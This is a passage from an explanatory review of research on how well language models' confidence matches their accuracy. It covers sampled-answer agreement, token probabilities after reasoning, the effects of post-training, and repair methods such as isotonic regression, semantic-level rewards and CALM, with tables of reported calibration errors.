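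In the mathematics tests, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned step by step, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. With reasoning on GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 60%, even if such majorities are nearly always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

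To test the proposed explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well models could learn to predict their own answers. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The test covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles:

1. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from the original model and reduced each to its final result.
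2. They trained the added parameters to produce those results straight from the question, whether or not the results were right.
3. On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured how far the predictions were from the original model's distribution of results.

The measure in the last step is

prediction gap = cross-entropy loss of the predictions − semantic entropy of the original model

The subtraction matters because a model whose answers vary a lot is hard to predict even when its probabilities are fully known. A gap of zero means the predictions match the distribution exactly.

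Models were well calibrated when the gap was small but not when it was large. The gap was large in all the step-by-step cases and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. That model's poor calibration is especially useful evidence because it can't be due to reasoning. Still, the test has only 15 data points, all from one family of models and one dataset, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between direct answers and reasoning.

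Under the theory, a model that reasons before answering can be poorly calibrated but need not be. Müller and colleagues found that agreement among long scientific answers was well calibrated, even though their models also reasoned before answering.

### Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Sampling many complete solutions is expensive, so researchers have also looked for a confidence in the token probabilities of a single solution. These probabilities answer a different question. If c stands for a chain of reasoning, the answer probability is an average over all possible chains:

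P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c), summed over every chain c

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to 42, and each of those chains makes the token "42" nearly certain as the final answer. The answer probability, averaged over all chains, is still about 60%.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested such signals on five post-trained open models. They used GSM8K, its harder variant GSMHard, and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. One measure of confidence was the average probability of the final answer's tokens, and another was the average over all tokens in the solution, including the reasoning. The table shows the results for two of the models, along with P(True).

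| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, all tokens | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 16.6 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| | GSMHard | 35.0% | 62.2 | 45.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| | GSMHard | 81.0% | 19.0 | 14.4 | 18.3 |

For Qwen, accuracy and the answer-token ECE add up to 100% in both rows. Qwen must therefore have given its answer tokens a probability of nearly 100% almost every time, whether the answer was right or wrong.

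Averaging over all tokens gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over the solution, since token probabilities drifted up when the solution ended correctly and down when it did not.

The low errors on GSM8K are nevertheless partly due to luck. Llama's average confidence over all tokens was between 77% and 88% on GSM8K. On GSMHard it was about 81%, assuming that almost all of the error was overconfidence. Accuracy was 47 points lower on GSMHard but confidence barely changed, so confidence matched accuracy only on the easier questions.

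Another method gave the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. Ma and colleagues repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its predictions for the answer tokens changed. The resulting ECE ranged from 2.8 to 18.8 points, but they had to choose separately for each model and dataset how much of the network to switch off.

### GPT-2, T5 and UnifiedQA reconsidered

Nakkiran and colleagues did not test the models in the older reports, so applying their theory to those models is an inference. GPT-2 meets the theory's conditions fairly well. It was a base model, and in Radford and colleagues' test it continued a list of questions and answers with a short answer, without reasoning first. The total probability it gave to all wordings of an answer with the same meaning should therefore be roughly calibrated.

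Radford and colleagues reported the probability of a single wording of each answer, but the theory concerns the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. Researchers estimate that total from how often sampled answers agree. GPT-2 seemed underconfident on its highest-probability answers, which would fit calibration over meanings, but those answers are too few to settle the matter.

T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in passages of text, which look little like exam questions with lettered options. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect T5 to be calibrated on such questions.

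UnifiedQA learned to answer questions from a small selection of datasets, so the theory would at most predict calibration on new questions of the same kinds, and only if the low loss on the training examples carried over to them. Nakkiran and colleagues think language models usually differ from overconfident image classifiers in whether the low loss carries over. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls. UnifiedQA's many passes over its smaller datasets resemble how classifiers are often trained.

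The theory also does not cover the candidate-normalised probabilities that Jiang and colleagues used as scores, which count only one wording of each option. This matters less for UnifiedQA than for T5, because UnifiedQA had learned to repeat one of the options in its prompt, so most of its probability probably fell on the listed wordings.

BERT is the simplest case because, as a classifier, it outputs the probability of each label directly. It can therefore make the loss-reducing change without predicting how a sentence will end. The theory would suggest that BERT is well calibrated on familiar data and less well calibrated on other data.

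### How post-training changes calibration

Unlike cross-entropy, a reward for right answers does not favour probabilities that match how often each answer is right. Suppose one answer is right on 60% of a group of similar questions and another is right on the remaining 40%. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model gives the first answer with a probability of p, its average reward is

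0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

A model that gives the likelier answer 60% of the time averages 0.52 points, while one that always gives it averages 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore favours always giving the likelier answer, so the model's samples all agree even on questions where it is right only 60% of the time.

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Some remained well calibrated, which the theory does not rule out. Wang and colleagues used a similar measure, also with 50 samples per question, and found that the five commercial models they tested on SimpleQA were overconfident. Base models answering SimpleQA directly, by contrast, were well calibrated.

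Three versions of Mistral-7B allow a closer comparison:

- the base model
- a version with supervised fine-tuning, which again uses cross-entropy, this time on example responses to instructions
- a version that went through the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other

The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. Because the DPO version started from the supervised one, the comparison suggests that the last stage of training caused the miscalibration, rather than instruction following in general. But fine-tuning with cross-entropy can still harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who named instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

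OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early example. It reported that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Researchers have since cited this result, along with a similar finding by Kadavath and colleagues, as evidence that training on human feedback can damage calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list two mechanisms that others have proposed. One is that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses, whether right or wrong. The other is that training for preferred responses leaves too little probability for the alternatives.

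They also tested in June 2026 whether asking a model for its confidence avoids the problem. They scored all four options of every MMLU question separately, using either P(True) or a percentage the model generated. The table shows the ECE for base models and for instruction-tuned models with their chat template.

| Model | P(True), base | P(True), instruction-tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, instruction-tuned |
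|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 23.3 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 21.4 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.3 | 19.4 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | 31.8 | 52.1 | 67.7 |

Instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated in every case. One option in four is right, so a model fully confident in every option would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 75 points. Gemma 3 4B's ECE was close to that with both methods.

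The base models were also poor at stating their confidence as a percentage, with errors of 17 to 52 points. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts how often a model repeats an answer, not how accurately it states its confidence.

Here too, a model can have a low ECE without separating right options from wrong ones, as with Si and colleagues' constant confidence. A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 18.75 (multiplied by 100). The base Gemma 3 4B scored 18.8 with P(True), so its confidences were no more useful than a constant. The base Llama 3.1 70B scored 9.9, so it did separate right options from wrong ones.

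The instruction-tuned models' confidences were also inconsistent. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. When the options appeared in the assistant's message, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options appeared in the user's message, it still ranged from 135% to 243%.

### Repairs that depend on the data

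Ma and colleagues also corrected confidences after training with isotonic regression, an alternative to temperature scaling. It replaces each raw confidence with an accuracy estimated from labelled examples, and never gives a higher raw confidence a lower new value. It cut the answer-token ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard from 62.2 points to 6.4, and as few as 50 labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement.

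The correction did not always carry over to other questions or models. A correction fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 20.9 points, but one fitted to its answers on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 18.9 points. A correction fitted to a Qwen model's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 45.8 points. This dependence on the data used for fitting is one reason to try changing the model itself.

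### Rewarding agreement only on right answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second reward to reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A right answer earns more if the other seven agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't:

reward = Q + λ × [Q × a + (1 − Q) × (1 − a)]

Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of the other answers that have the same meaning, and λ is the weight of the second reward. With a reward for correctness alone, a model that repeats one wrong answer eight times scores the same as one that gives eight different wrong answers. The second reward penalises repeating a wrong answer, so agreement among the answers becomes a sign that they are right.

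The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. The table shows averages over all four.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, both rewards | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 74.7% | 76.7% | 83.4% |
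| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.9 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 20.6 | 13.0 | 74.3% | 74.8% | 80.5% |

The combined reward improved calibration and ranking. The correctness reward alone hardly changed the average ECE, although Yu and colleagues introduce their method by arguing that such rewards damage calibration. The models they trained had already been post-trained, so much of the damage may have occurred earlier.

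For these ECE figures, the researchers calculated confidence as e^(−H), where H is the semantic entropy, rather than as the share of samples in the largest group. If a model gives three meanings probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, this confidence is 48%, not 75%. It can never exceed the probability of the most likely meaning, so it makes overconfident models look less overconfident. With four other ways of calculating confidence, the combined reward still gave the lowest average ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the improvement does not depend on this choice alone.

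On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8% with the correctness reward alone, but only to 27.0% with both rewards. One possible reason is that λ rose from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, an answer that matches none of the other seven earns 1 point if it is right and 1.2 if it is wrong. On questions the model rarely gets right, the reward could therefore favour varied wrong answers over the occasional right one.

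### Training models to spread their probability

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to spread their probability more evenly, because preference training mostly causes overconfidence. The lower level of their method, CALM, fine-tunes the model with a cross-entropy loss that includes adjustable temperatures and offsets for individual tokens. The upper level changes those settings to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. Maximizing entropy alone would lead the model to give every token the same probability, so the lower level is meant to preserve accuracy.

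In the main test, the researchers trained four models on general instructions and gave them multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, medicine and other exam subjects. They compared CALM with temperature scaling fitted on other data.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
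| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered the ECE of all four models, while temperature scaling raised it for two of them. ECE fell the most for Mistral-7B, but the model's accuracy also dropped by 8 points. The results for Mistral and Llama varied noticeably between training runs.

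When the researchers had labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions, temperature scaling did better than CALM on every model. Its ECE was between 2.2 and 5.9 points, compared with 3.8 to 25.3 for CALM, and it left accuracy unchanged. CALM is therefore mainly useful when a developer does not know what questions users will ask. Increasing entropy would also be the wrong correction for an underconfident model, such as a base model that reasons step by step.

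Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers, measuring confidence by how much sampled answers agreed in meaning. Training on PopQA lowered the four models' average ECE on TriviaQA from 8.5 points to 6.7. The improvement was small partly because the initial error was smaller. Before CALM, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 7.4 points on these questions, compared with 33.5 on multiple choice, so the same preference-trained model can be badly overconfident in its option letters and fairly well calibrated in the answers it writes.
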